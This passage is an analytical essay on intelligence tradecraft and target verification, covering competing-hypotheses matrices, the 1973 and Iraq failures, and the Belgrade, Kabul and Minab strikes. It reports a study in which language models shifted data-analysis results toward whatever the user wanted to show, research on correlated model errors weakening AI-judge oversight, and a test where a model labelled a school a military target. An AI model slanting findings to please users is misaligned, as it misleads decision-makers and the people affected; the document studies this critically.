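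The most elaborate technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised it and calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process" in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, calls Heuer's work "widely influential today". The analyst lists every reasonable explanation and every relevant piece of evidence in a table, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Next, the analyst drops the evidence that doesn't help to choose between explanations, ranks the explanations by how much evidence contradicts them, and checks whether the ranking depends on one or two items. Finally, the analyst reports the result and names future signs that would change it.

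### A small matrix

Suppose the analyst adds a third explanation for the fuel and the cancelled leave. The colonel may be about to move troops secretly to the border, where smugglers have been shooting at patrols. The embassy supplies two new facts. The army normally notifies foreign attachés before an exercise, but this time it hasn't. The colonel's wife and children are still living in the capital, although a man planning a coup would probably have sent them away.

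ACH uses ratings from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and adds up only the negative ones.

| Evidence | Coup | Exercise | Border move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave cancelled | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Fuel trucks on three nights | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| No notice to attachés | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Colonel's family still in the capital | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−2** | **0** |

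The top two rows, which are the clerk's whole report, support all three explanations equally well, so they don't help choose between them. An analyst who began with the coup in mind would have counted them as two pieces of support for it. The ranking depends entirely on the bottom two rows. If the army's notice is merely late, the exercise loses its −2 and ties with the border move, so somebody should check whether the notice is late before looking further into the trucks.

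We can make the same point with probabilities. Suppose the analyst starts with 20% for a coup, 60% for an exercise and 20% for a border move, and thinks cancelled leave is 90% likely under each. Multiplying each starting figure by 0.9 gives 18, 54 and 18, which are still 20%, 60% and 20% of their total, so the cancelled leave doesn't change the probabilities. If the missing notice is 80% likely under a coup or a border move but only 10% likely before an exercise, the starting figures become 16, 6 and 16. The chance of an exercise is then 6 out of 38, so it falls from 60% to about 16%.

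The second fact concerns the colonel's family, who we assume would stay in the capital 30% of the time before a coup and 90% of the time otherwise. If the two facts are independent given each explanation, the chances are about 20% for a coup, 22% for an exercise and 59% for a border move (these add up to 101% because of rounding). ACH also puts the border move first, but it ranks a coup above an exercise. The probabilities reverse that order because exercises were three times as common as coups to begin with, and ACH has no step that takes this into account.

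### October 1973

In the autumn of 1973, Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal, and Syria reinforced its lines facing the Golan Heights. Israel had captured the Sinai from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. On October 5, Israeli military intelligence still rated the chance of war as low. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon.

The Israelis had plenty of evidence. They also had a theory, which they called "the Concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could hit Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The theory came from good intelligence about what Egypt's leaders thought, and for some years it was correct. But late in 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons. His army would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the cover of its own anti-aircraft missiles.

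Egypt had also announced an exercise. Like the fuel trucks in the matrix, the troops, bridging equipment and ammunition near the canal were therefore consistent with both an exercise and an attack, and the analysts chose between them based on their theory. They should have given more weight to evidence that was hard to explain by an exercise. In the last two days before the war, the Soviet Union hurriedly flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, wrote two papers in early October arguing that the exercise was a cover for war, but his superior didn't pass them on.

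Military intelligence did have a decent reason for confidence, though. In the spring of 1973 Egypt had also seemed ready to attack, and Israel had taken expensive precautions. Military intelligence had said war was unlikely then too, and it had been right. That success made the theory look better tested than it was.

An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, severely criticised military intelligence. It also wanted other bodies, including the foreign ministry, to produce their own assessments so that the government would no longer depend on military intelligence alone. Military intelligence set up a small review unit to act as devil's advocate. The unit's nickname, *ipcha mistabra*, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". It can question any assessment and send its papers straight to senior decision-makers, so a superior can't suppress them as Siman-Tov's superior did with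 his.

The unit still existed on October 7, 2023, when Hamas surprised Israel again. That doesn't prove it useless, since nobody can count the mistakes it prevented. But everyone knows that a standing devil's advocate's job is to disagree, so they can easily ignore its objections. A key assumptions check might have worked better in 1973 if analysts had asked whether the Concept was still true, and what they would expect to see if Sadat had dropped his condition.

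### The aluminium tubes

In 1973 the dissent didn't reach the most senior officials. The October 2002 American estimate on Iraq included dissent, but this didn't change its main judgment.

Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it for a bomb. They pointed to the strong alloy, the tight manufacturing tolerances and the secrecy of the purchase. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

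| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alloy | fits | fits |
| Secret purchase | fits | fits |
| Same diameter as tubes in Iraq's existing rockets | coincidence | fits |
| Thick walls | fits badly | fits |

Iraq's secrecy about buying the aluminum tubes was weak evidence that they were for centrifuges, because sanctions gave it a reason to hide purchases for rockets too. The tight tolerances looked more suspicious, but engineers copying a rocket they don't fully understand may also ask for more precision than they need. The tubes' size and wall thickness were stronger evidence because they suited rockets more than centrifuges, and the people best able to judge those features were the ones who disputed the centrifuge assessment.

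But the estimate gave the majority's view, that the tubes were part of the "compelling evidence" that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, and recorded the dissents alongside it. The Department of Energy rejected the centrifuge explanation but weakened the effect of its objection by accepting, on other grounds, that the nuclear programme had restarted. Only the State Department's bureau disputed both claims. A reader counting agencies would have seen a large majority for the main judgment, but on the technical question, knowledge of centrifuges mattered much more than the number of agencies. After the invasion, investigators concluded that the tubes had been for rockets.

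In both of these failures, somebody had already proposed the correct explanation. The Iraq estimate even met the later standard for addressing alternatives, at least on the surface. But it lacked a plain account of what would remain of the nuclear judgment if the Energy Department was right about the tubes. An AI-written assessment can easily have the same fault. If asked, a model will add a well-written paragraph headed "Alternative view" to any report, and it can do so without changing the conclusion.

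The tubes case also supports the complaint in Mattis's *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* (2016) that tradecraft had become an industry of its own after September 11 and Iraq. General methods can't replace knowledge of the subject. An analyst who doesn't know how thick a centrifuge wall should be will get the matrix wrong, however carefully they follow the method.

### What happened when researchers tested the techniques

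For decades nobody properly tested most of these techniques. Heuer noted in 2009 that no part of the American intelligence agencies had the authority or money to do so, according to *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research institute RAND.

The most direct test of ACH involved 50 analysts who were at a British intelligence organisation for training and had about 14 months' experience on average. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) both describe this test. They cover the same people doing the same task, so they count as one experiment.

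Half the analysts, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it. The others worked however they liked. Everyone had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), twelve facts about the man, such as his age and languages, and the share of each tribe that each fact described. They could assume the man had told the truth. If the twelve facts were treated as independent, the right answer was a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe and a 31% chance that he belonged to the Dengo, the largest tribe.

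| | Used ACH | Chose own method |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Conclusion matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

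Both groups did badly. The analysts were right about a third of the time, and someone picking a tribe at random would be right a quarter of the time. Random numbers would have given an average error of 33 points. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, since the man belonged to exactly one tribe.

ACH didn't measurably improve accuracy. Mandel and colleagues lean towards thinking it did harm, but the difference in error was small enough to be chance. With 25 people in each group, the margin around that difference runs from about 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against, which rules out a large benefit on this task but not a small one.

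The ACH group was more likely to notice all twelve facts and much better at judging which were useful, but its probabilities were no more accurate. Neglecting the sizes of the tribes probably hurt its accuracy, and ACH has no step that would have reminded the group to consider them. The method also reduces evidence to a few coarse grades without defining them. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which three analysts agree that five facts weakly contradict explanation A and that three facts contradict B more strongly, yet they reach different answers. They all score A at −5. The first analyst gives each fact against B a −2, for a total of −6, so A wins. The second gives one of those facts a −1 instead, and the explanations tie. The third gives all three a −1, and B wins.

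People trained in ACH often don't follow it. Only 5 of the 25 followed its central rule of counting only the evidence that contradicts a hypothesis. Most also counted supporting evidence, which Dhami and colleagues think was sensible because that evidence also bears on whether a hypothesis is true. They also found that the British defence intelligence handbook's scoring instructions differ from the official method. So the experiment tested ACH as analysts learn and use it after half a day of training, and can't show how well an expert who followed the method faithfully would do.

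Simple arithmetic worked better than the technique. When the researchers scaled each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell from 23 points to 13. A slightly different correction, followed by averaging all 50 analysts' estimates, reduced the error to 9 points, and groups of three got most of the benefit from averaging. But averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, so much of that gain came from extreme guesses cancelling out. There is better evidence that averaging helped in the ranking of the four tribes, which became more accurate when analysts' estimates were averaged but not when random numbers were.

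### What the defenders reply

Defenders of ACH object that real intelligence problems never come with exact percentages and a complete list of answers, as this puzzle did. Both papers reply that if the method doesn't help on an easy problem, there is little reason to expect it to help on an ambiguous one. That seems right for weighing evidence. But the puzzle supplied all four explanations, so it couldn't test whether ACH helps an analyst think of one that everybody has missed, like the border move.

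Mandel and colleagues also found that the groups were about equally poor at ranking explanations. This weakens another defence of ACH, that it is meant for ranking explanations and so shouldn't be scored on probabilities. Heuer recommended ACH partly because it leaves an audit trail that shows others how an analyst reached a judgment. That would be valuable even if ACH didn't improve accuracy. But 9 of the 25 analysts reached conclusions that didn't match their own revised matrix, so an inspector reading one of those matrices would find reasons for a different conclusion from the one the analyst gave.

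Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson, quoted by Artner and colleagues, argued from "face validity" that there is some reason to use a technique if it targets a known weakness in human thinking and seems to overcome it. But people also thought bloodletting looked sensible, so face validity is a reason to try a technique and doesn't show that it works.

Artner and colleagues offer somewhat better support to defenders of structured techniques. They read 63 American intelligence products from 2013 and 2014 and found that 18 showed signs of these techniques. Those 18 generally covered a wider range of outcomes than the others and identified their assumptions more clearly. Several of the others just projected current trends forward. One of the best papers examined four assumptions behind a popular view to see whether each had once been true but no longer was, as Israeli analysts needed to do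 with their own assumptions in 1973.

Artner and colleagues warn against generalising from this pilot review. They didn't measure accuracy, and analysts who use a technique may also have more time or better managers. The earlier experiments they discuss had mixed results. In a study published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one trial but had little effect in another. A 2004 experiment found that ACH reduced the tendency to favour evidence for one's first idea, but only among people with no intelligence background. Academic studies of devil's advocacy found that it doesn't always make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in what they already thought, perhaps because they feel that hearing the other side is enough to have dealt with it.

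Techniques such as analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) seem to make analysts consider and write down more possibilities, which is useful to a minister planning for several outcomes. There is no good evidence that they make the final judgment more accurate. An agency that requires an AI system to complete an ACH matrix should expect about the same result.

Software could fix some of what went wrong in Britain. A program can apply the same grade to the same strength of evidence every time, include the starting probabilities, and make the totals add up to 100%. But a person or another system must still supply the explanations and ratings, and if a language model supplies them, what the user hoped to hear may influence them.

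### Models that find what they were asked to find

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested for this influence directly. They invented five years of data on the prices of medical procedures at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger in that time, so they knew the true effect of the mergers. Mergers eventually raised prices by 7–10% in three departments and not at all in three others, an average of about 4%. The rise was gradual, so a competent analyst who averaged over the whole period would find an increase of about 2%.

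Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data by writing and running their own code. Each analysis began with one of three instructions. In the neutral version, the user asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the other two, the user wrote "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". The data were identical for all three. Google's models did each version 15 times because they cost more to run, and the other models did each version 30 times. The models also repeated the task on a second dataset that relabelled the hospitals as shops, for a total of 2,160 analyses.

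Among the best-performing models, asking for a rise generally pushed the estimate up, and asking for no rise pushed it towards zero. The second effect was especially strong in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were the newest and strongest models in the test. Allen and Peterson call accuracy under the neutral instruction "intelligence" and resistance to the slanted one "integrity". They measured the loss of integrity as

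(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate,

so a model that found 2% when asked neutrally and 0.5% when asked to show no rise would have given up 75% of its finding. The models that scored highest on intelligence tended to score lowest on integrity.

Allen and Peterson suggest that the same skills make a strong model accurate and lead it to give way under pressure. It knows several respectable ways to analyse the data and is good at guessing what answer the user wants, so it can find a respectable way to reach that answer. That's plausible, but fourteen models is a small sample, and part of the pattern may come from the measure, because a weak model that finds nothing under the neutral instruction has no finding to abandon under pressure. We can more safely conclude that accuracy didn't protect the strongest models than that it caused them to give way.

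Another possible explanation is that the models were only being helpful, since a person who writes "I want to show" may be asking for an advocate. Allen and Peterson respond by comparing the models to a calculator. If someone says they need the answer to be 5, types 2+2, and gets 5, the calculator is broken. A helpful model could present the result kindly without changing the number. Newer models have since replaced all of the strongest ones in the test and may behave differently, but an agency can repeat the experiment on whichever model it uses.

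This looks a lot like politicised analysis, in which analysts bend a judgment towards what their leaders want. In both cases, the conclusion moves towards a known preferred answer even though the evidence hasn't changed. A minister's office that asks an AI system to "set out the evidence that the colonel is planning a coup" has probably signalled a preferred answer without meaning to.

The comparison fails in several ways, though. An analyst under pressure has a career to protect and usually some idea of what an honest answer would be. He can complain, resign or write a dissent. The experiment does not show that the models had an honest answer and hid it, and Allen and Peterson decline to draw conclusions about human motives from their results. Pressure on people is also harder to see. It may come from months of repeated questions in which nobody states the answer they want. In the experiment,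 it was a sentence in the instructions, which a system can log.

Testing a model is also much easier than testing an analyst, because the model can answer the same question again within minutes, with no memory of the first attempt. Allen and Peterson recommend asking the question neutrally, then as someone who hopes for a yes, then as someone who hopes for a no. If the chance of a coup comes out at 55%, 80% and 25%, the minister shouldn't rely on any of them. If all three are close to 55%, the wording isn't having much effect on the estimate, though the estimate can still be wrong. Better still, someone who doesn't know what the minister hopes for can write the question.

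### Whether a second model is a second opinion

Debora Pfaff, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, argues in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (June 2026) that AI affects analysis before anyone reaches a conclusion, because it helps to frame the problem and choose the options. It may steer analysts towards the most common interpretation. Junior analysts who ask a model instead of a mentor may also get less practice in arguing. If the analyst, the reviewer and the devil's advocate all start from the same model's summary, they may agree only because they share that starting point.

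Pfaff makes five recommendations:

1. Mark which parts of a product came from AI, and describe the prompts.
2. Require dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques, so that human thinking stays at the centre.
3. Use several AI models together with human judgment, so that the tools don't all push towards one answer.
4. Train analysts to recognise invented content, bias and overconfidence in AI output.
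5. Set up audit logs, validation steps and reviews to find out when AI-derived judgments led to mistakes.

Her article argues for the proposals but reports no experiment, so they need support from elsewhere. The first has that support, since a reviewer needs to see the prompt if six words in it can change the result. The second relies on techniques with a weak record on accuracy, although they may still protect the habit of disagreeing. The third is useful only to the extent that the models differ from one another.

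Those differences are smaller than the number of companies suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree by chance a third of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

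Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own. Both papers used models that are now old, and mostly multiple-choice questions. The 2026 results from Allen and Peterson suggest that the problem extends to longer work, since the leading models of four rival companies all moved in the same direction when the user wanted a finding of no effect. A second model that gets the same slanted question is likely to confirm the first one's slanted answer.

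A second model is well worth running even if it shares some of the first model's mistakes. Suppose one model makes ten mistakes in a hundred judgments, and a second, working separately, also gets five of those ten wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those five cases, the two agree on three mistakes and disagree on the other seven. A person who looks into every disagreement has a chance to catch those seven. But a reviewer will probably trust the other three wrong answers more than before, because both models gave them. If the models' mistakes were unrelated and each was wrong a tenth of the time, they would agree on at most about one of the ten.

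The second model can receive only the raw cable and photographs, with a neutral question, and list its own explanations before anyone compares the two models' answers. If it instead reads the first model's finished page and has to say whether it agrees, it starts from the coup explanation. A third run can argue for whichever explanation came second. People rarely had time for these checks, but they take little effort with models.

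The models will still have some of the same gaps in their knowledge. Two models may both have learned from books about other armies that colonels don't cancel leave for exercises. The defence attaché, who has watched this army prepare for its exercises, may know within a minute that this isn't true here, so the attaché is a better check on that assumption than a third model.

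## Checking an assessment before someone acts on it

Even a sound assessment goes out of date. In the coup case, suppose the minister approves the evacuation on Monday, for a flight on Thursday. On Wednesday the army sends the attachés its late notice of an exercise. Unless somebody rechecks the assessment before the aircraft takes off, the ministry will carry out a decision that the minister would no longer make.

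Armed forces have detailed rules for checking an assessment before acting on it, because they cannot undo a missile strike. These rules, and three cases in which they failed, are useful to anyone who lets an AI system act.

### Two questions about a target

American doctrine divides the check in two. Target vetting assesses whether the intelligence about a target is accurate, and target validation assesses whether striking it would serve the commander's aims and be lawful. If a file describes a warehouse as an arms depot, vetting checks whether it really holds arms. Validation takes the file's description as given, so a warehouse full of flour can pass if striking an arms depot there would be useful and lawful.

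The rules are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual that all the American services share for choosing targets.

| Check | Question | Who answers | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Is the target what the file describes? | Intelligence agencies, if the commander asks | While staff develop the target | Optional |
| Validation | Would a strike serve the commander's aims and be lawful? | A validation board or similar body | Before the target joins the approved list | Standard step |
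| Collateral damage estimate | Who and what else might the strike harm? | Trained and certified staff | When planners match weapons to targets | Standard step for conventional lethal weapons |
| Second look | Do the agencies have concerns? | Intelligence agencies | Before the decision to strike | Recommended, especially after a long delay |

The check on the facts is the optional one because, according to the Joint Chiefs, vetting every target would strain the agencies and leave them less time for the difficult ones. The commander therefore asks for vetting only when there is a high risk that the file is wrong about the target, or when a site may have both military and civilian uses. The agencies' answer clarifies the risk but doesn't bind the commander, who still bears that risk.

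That's a reasonable way to ration scarce experts, but nobody looks for a problem until someone suspects one. If a file is wrong but looks ordinary, the commander has no reason to ask.

Asking outside agencies for a second opinion is optional, but the commander's own staff, who may have written the file, must still check the target. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike, points out that the same doctrine requires current target data and directs targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an inherited label. The law of war also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

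Most of the later steps can't make up for a missing check on the facts, because they rely on the file. A lawyer who reads that a building is a barracks will conclude that it is a lawful target, and the staff who estimate collateral damage will expect few civilians in it. Strikes with a high expected civilian toll need approval from the defence secretary or the president. If the file lists a school as a barracks, the expected toll is low and the decision stays at a lower level, so a worse mistake in the file may lead to less scrutiny of the strike.

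Another safeguard is the no-strike list, which names places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as schools, hospitals and the embassies of countries outside the war. It protects a place only if the place is listed at its current address.

*Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a Pentagon manual's warning that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions". The Joint Chiefs of Staff added target vetting to the 2007 edition of their own manual, eight years after the case that best shows why they needed it.

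### Belgrade, 1999

On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 other people. George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the mistake to a U.S. House committee that July. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought and sold arms, and it was the only target the CIA nominated during the campaign.

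The CIA had the right street address for the headquarters but no map that showed the building. The officer who worked on the target estimated the building's position from three maps, dated 1989, 1996 and 1997, using the way house numbers ran along parallel streets. Soldiers learn similar methods to find their way on the ground, where an approximate position is good enough. The officer's estimate was about 300 metres off and matched the location of the embassy.

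Other staff then checked several databases for protected sites near the location. The Chinese had moved to their new embassy in 1996, and American officials had visited them there, but every database still listed the embassy at its old address across the city. Because the databases all had the same error, checking several gave no more protection than checking one.

Tenet described a bad method of finding the building, databases that nobody had kept up to date, and a series of reviews that caught neither problem. Just Security gives the usual short explanation, that the map was outdated. Newer maps might have prevented the bombing, but so might a reviewer who asked how the CIA knew that this was the right building.

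In the days before the attack, an intelligence officer who suspected that the building wasn't the arms agency's headquarters told people working on the strike, and tried again to raise the doubt on the day itself. The officer didn't know that the building was an embassy. No manager senior enough to stop the bombing heard about the doubt, much as Colin Powell later didn't hear the doubts about Curveball.

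The reviewers did plenty of what later doctrine calls validation (checking that a target is legitimate) and almost no vetting (checking that the intelligence about it is accurate). An arms agency's headquarters was a defensible target, but debating that point would not have corrected coordinates that were 300 metres off.

### Kabul, 2021

Three days before the American drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, where the United States was evacuating people before it left the country. American forces had intelligence that another attack was coming and that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla.

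They spotted a white Corolla that morning and followed it by drone for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He picked up colleagues, made stops around the city and loaded containers into the car. *The New York Times* later found that the containers had held water. When he drove into his family's courtyard, a missile killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

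Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He concluded that the people involved had honestly believed they were stopping an imminent attack and had not broken the law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The strike team had not found the Corolla that the intelligence was about. They had watched a different one for eight hours and interpreted a day of errands as part of a bomb plot.

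Corollas are extremely common in Kabul, so seeing a white one was weak evidence. Watching for longer didn't help much, because an aid worker and a bomber might both make stops, meet people and load heavy containers. In the matrix from the coup case, these facts would fit both columns.

The footage also showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. The inspector general thought the child would be easy to miss in real time unless someone was looking for one, and the team was looking for a bomb.

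He recommended that strike teams include a red team, here meaning someone who challenges the team's conclusions as the strike develops, rather than someone who plays the opponent. He also wanted better information sharing among the people involved and a review of how they check for civilians just before a strike.

The recommendation for a red team is sensible, though devil's advocates have a mixed record. A red team would probably work best with a specific task, because an instruction to argue against the strike encourages general argument. A second person told to look only for children in the courtyard, and to report any they saw, would have been watching the right part of the screen.

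The usual separation of vetting and validation hardly applied, because the team had hours for the whole job and minutes for the final part. JP 3-60 allows for such targets of opportunity, which staff handle within the current day's operations instead of through the slower planned process. The law does too, because what counts as feasible depends on the time available, but at Minab there was plenty of time.

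### Minab, 2026

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, all identified by name, and lists 123 of them as children, none older than 13. The local Iranian prosecutor gave a total of 156 in April, down from an earlier official figure of 168. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more in March. Airwars' figure is the best to use because its researchers looked for independent evidence of each death.

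According to Just Security, which drew mostly on press reports, the building once belonged to a base of the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were taken down, and three public entrances were opened. The new school had a sports field painted on the asphalt, blue and pink walls, and a web presence going back years. The rest of the base stayed in use next door and was a lawful target.

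The conversion was plain in satellite images. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst flagged the changes at the site, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised. The note was on file for almost seven years before the strike, but the analyst had made it in a tool that had no link to the database of targets, and the people who planned the strike never saw it.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly produced the coordinates from this entry and old imagery, without looking at current images.

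They may also have had explicit warnings. Three sources told CNN that the software for developing targets displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If the sources are right, somebody had anticipated almost exactly this mistake and built an alarm for it, but people in a hurry still decided whether to stop.

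It is still unclear whether anyone vetted the target. Under the doctrine, Central Command could have asked the intelligence agencies to look at the site again, but a building that the DIA listed as part of a naval base would not have seemed doubtful. A military lawyer would normally have reviewed the target too. Just Security notes that a legal review based on the old entry would not have found the error, so it blames the system more than any one person.

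Just Security describes three missile hits and asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first. Airwars found some accounts of two hits and others of three. After the first hit, the head teacher reportedly moved pupils into the prayer room and phoned their parents, and the next missile struck that room. One teacher who survived said the second missile hit less than a minute after the first. If so, Central Command could have done little in between, and the only real chance to check the target was before the first launch.

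The lawyers disagree less than one might expect. Just Security argues that failing to verify a fixed building, visible from above, is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible, but that an honest mistake falls well short of the intent a war crime requires. It considers dereliction of duty a more realistic charge. Lawfare adds that failing to keep no-strike lists current could itself violate the law of war, and that sufficiently reckless individuals might be guilty of a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that a United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

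Some of the people who might have caught the error had left before the war. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a Pentagon programme from 2022 had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm went from ten people to one. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties. Some of them presumably worked on it, so they aren't neutral, but a team that maps schools would address the problem at Minab fairly directly.

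Nearly all of this comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Egypt Independent reported that Central Command has had an independent investigation's findings since April, and that an official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to hold the report back until after the November elections. The report was still unpublished late that month.

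### What part AI played

The campaign relied heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that Maven picked out top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Anthropic's Claude model was part of Maven, and The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, the day of the Minab strike.

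People blamed AI for the strike on the school in Iran almost at once. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said the error was human. Officials quoted in other coverage that month also thought AI was unlikely to be the cause, according to Just Security. In September, however, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators had cited overreliance on AI among the causes. It also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

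These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The wrong label was a human failure, since people wrote the entry, left it unchanged for a decade and kept the 2019 note in a separate tool. As Belgrade showed, such failures can happen without AI. But people may have failed to question the label in February 2026 because it arrived in a machine's list of recommendations. Just Security raised this possibility in March, arguing that if Maven took in the DIA's old entries without checking them, it didn't create the error but may have "laundered" it by giving it "a false aura of analytical confidence".

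Another reason to give Bloomberg's September report somewhat more weight is that it came later. Semafor's sources spoke in March, before the investigators had submitted their findings. Both accounts still rely on people describing a document that outsiders can't read.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but a person who approves a machine's recommended target without opening the file has also made the final decision. Human approval is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the assessment.

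To divide the blame properly, the investigators would need to know whether the site came from Maven's list or from an older war plan, whether Maven displayed the date of the DIA's entry, how long the approving officer had the file open, and who dismissed the alerts. Software usually records these details. It would also help to know how many of the 1,000 first-day targets people rejected. If they rejected almost none, the review was probably a formality for all of them.

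Semafor also pointed out that automation may make fewer mistakes per strike than people and still kill more civilians if it allows many more strikes. This holds whoever was to blame. For example, a staff that prepares 50 targets a day with errors in 4% of them would make two mistakes a day, while a staff that uses an AI system to prepare 1,000 with errors in 1% would make ten.

A test from November gives some idea of how a current model handles such a case. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 simulated targeting work that included a primary school in Iran. The model labelled the school a military target in 69–72% of runs, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). How bad that is depends on what information the model was given. A model given only an old entry for a naval building will label the site military,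 as most officers would, but one that does so when also given a recent image of a playground fails to account for the evidence. Either way, the rate is far too high to treat the model's agreement as verification.

### Approving an action doesn't check the facts

An approval step does little about wrong facts, which can build up when no one rechecks a list. Suppose that each year 0.5% of the sites on a target list change use in a way that matters, for example from barracks to school. After ten years without a recheck, 0.995^10, or about 95.1%, of the entries are still right. On a list of 1,000 targets, about 49 are wrong.

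A validation board then goes through the list and rejects a tenth of the targets because they wouldn't help the campaign or would break the rules. The board works from the files, and the wrong files look just like the right ones, so it also rejects about a tenth of the wrong ones. That leaves 900 approved targets, about 44 of them wrong. The share of errors is still 4.9%, even though the board may have done its own job perfectly.

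The half-percent rate is invented, and a real board would sometimes notice that something looked wrong. But the result doesn't depend on the rate. Reviewers who use only the information that contains the mistake can't tell the mistaken cases from the others.

The same thing happens when an AI agent asks a person for permission. Suppose the agent in the coup case writes to the duty officer, "The colonel has cancelled all leave and a coup is likely. Shall I book the aircraft and message the families?" The officer can judge whether an evacuation is a sensible response to a likely coup, but can't tell from the message whether the colonel has cancelled leave. If the officer clicks "approve", the ministry's log will show that a human reviewed the evacuation, and later readers may assume that a human confirmed that a coup was likely.

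It would be better to ask two questions, preferably to two people. Someone who can reach the sources should answer whether the leave is cancelled today, and someone with authority over the embassy should answer whether to evacuate if it is. The first answer should include its evidence, such as the attaché's name and the time of the call, so that the second person can see whether anyone has checked. If nobody has, the claim should be marked "unverified" in the log and stay marked that way even after approval.

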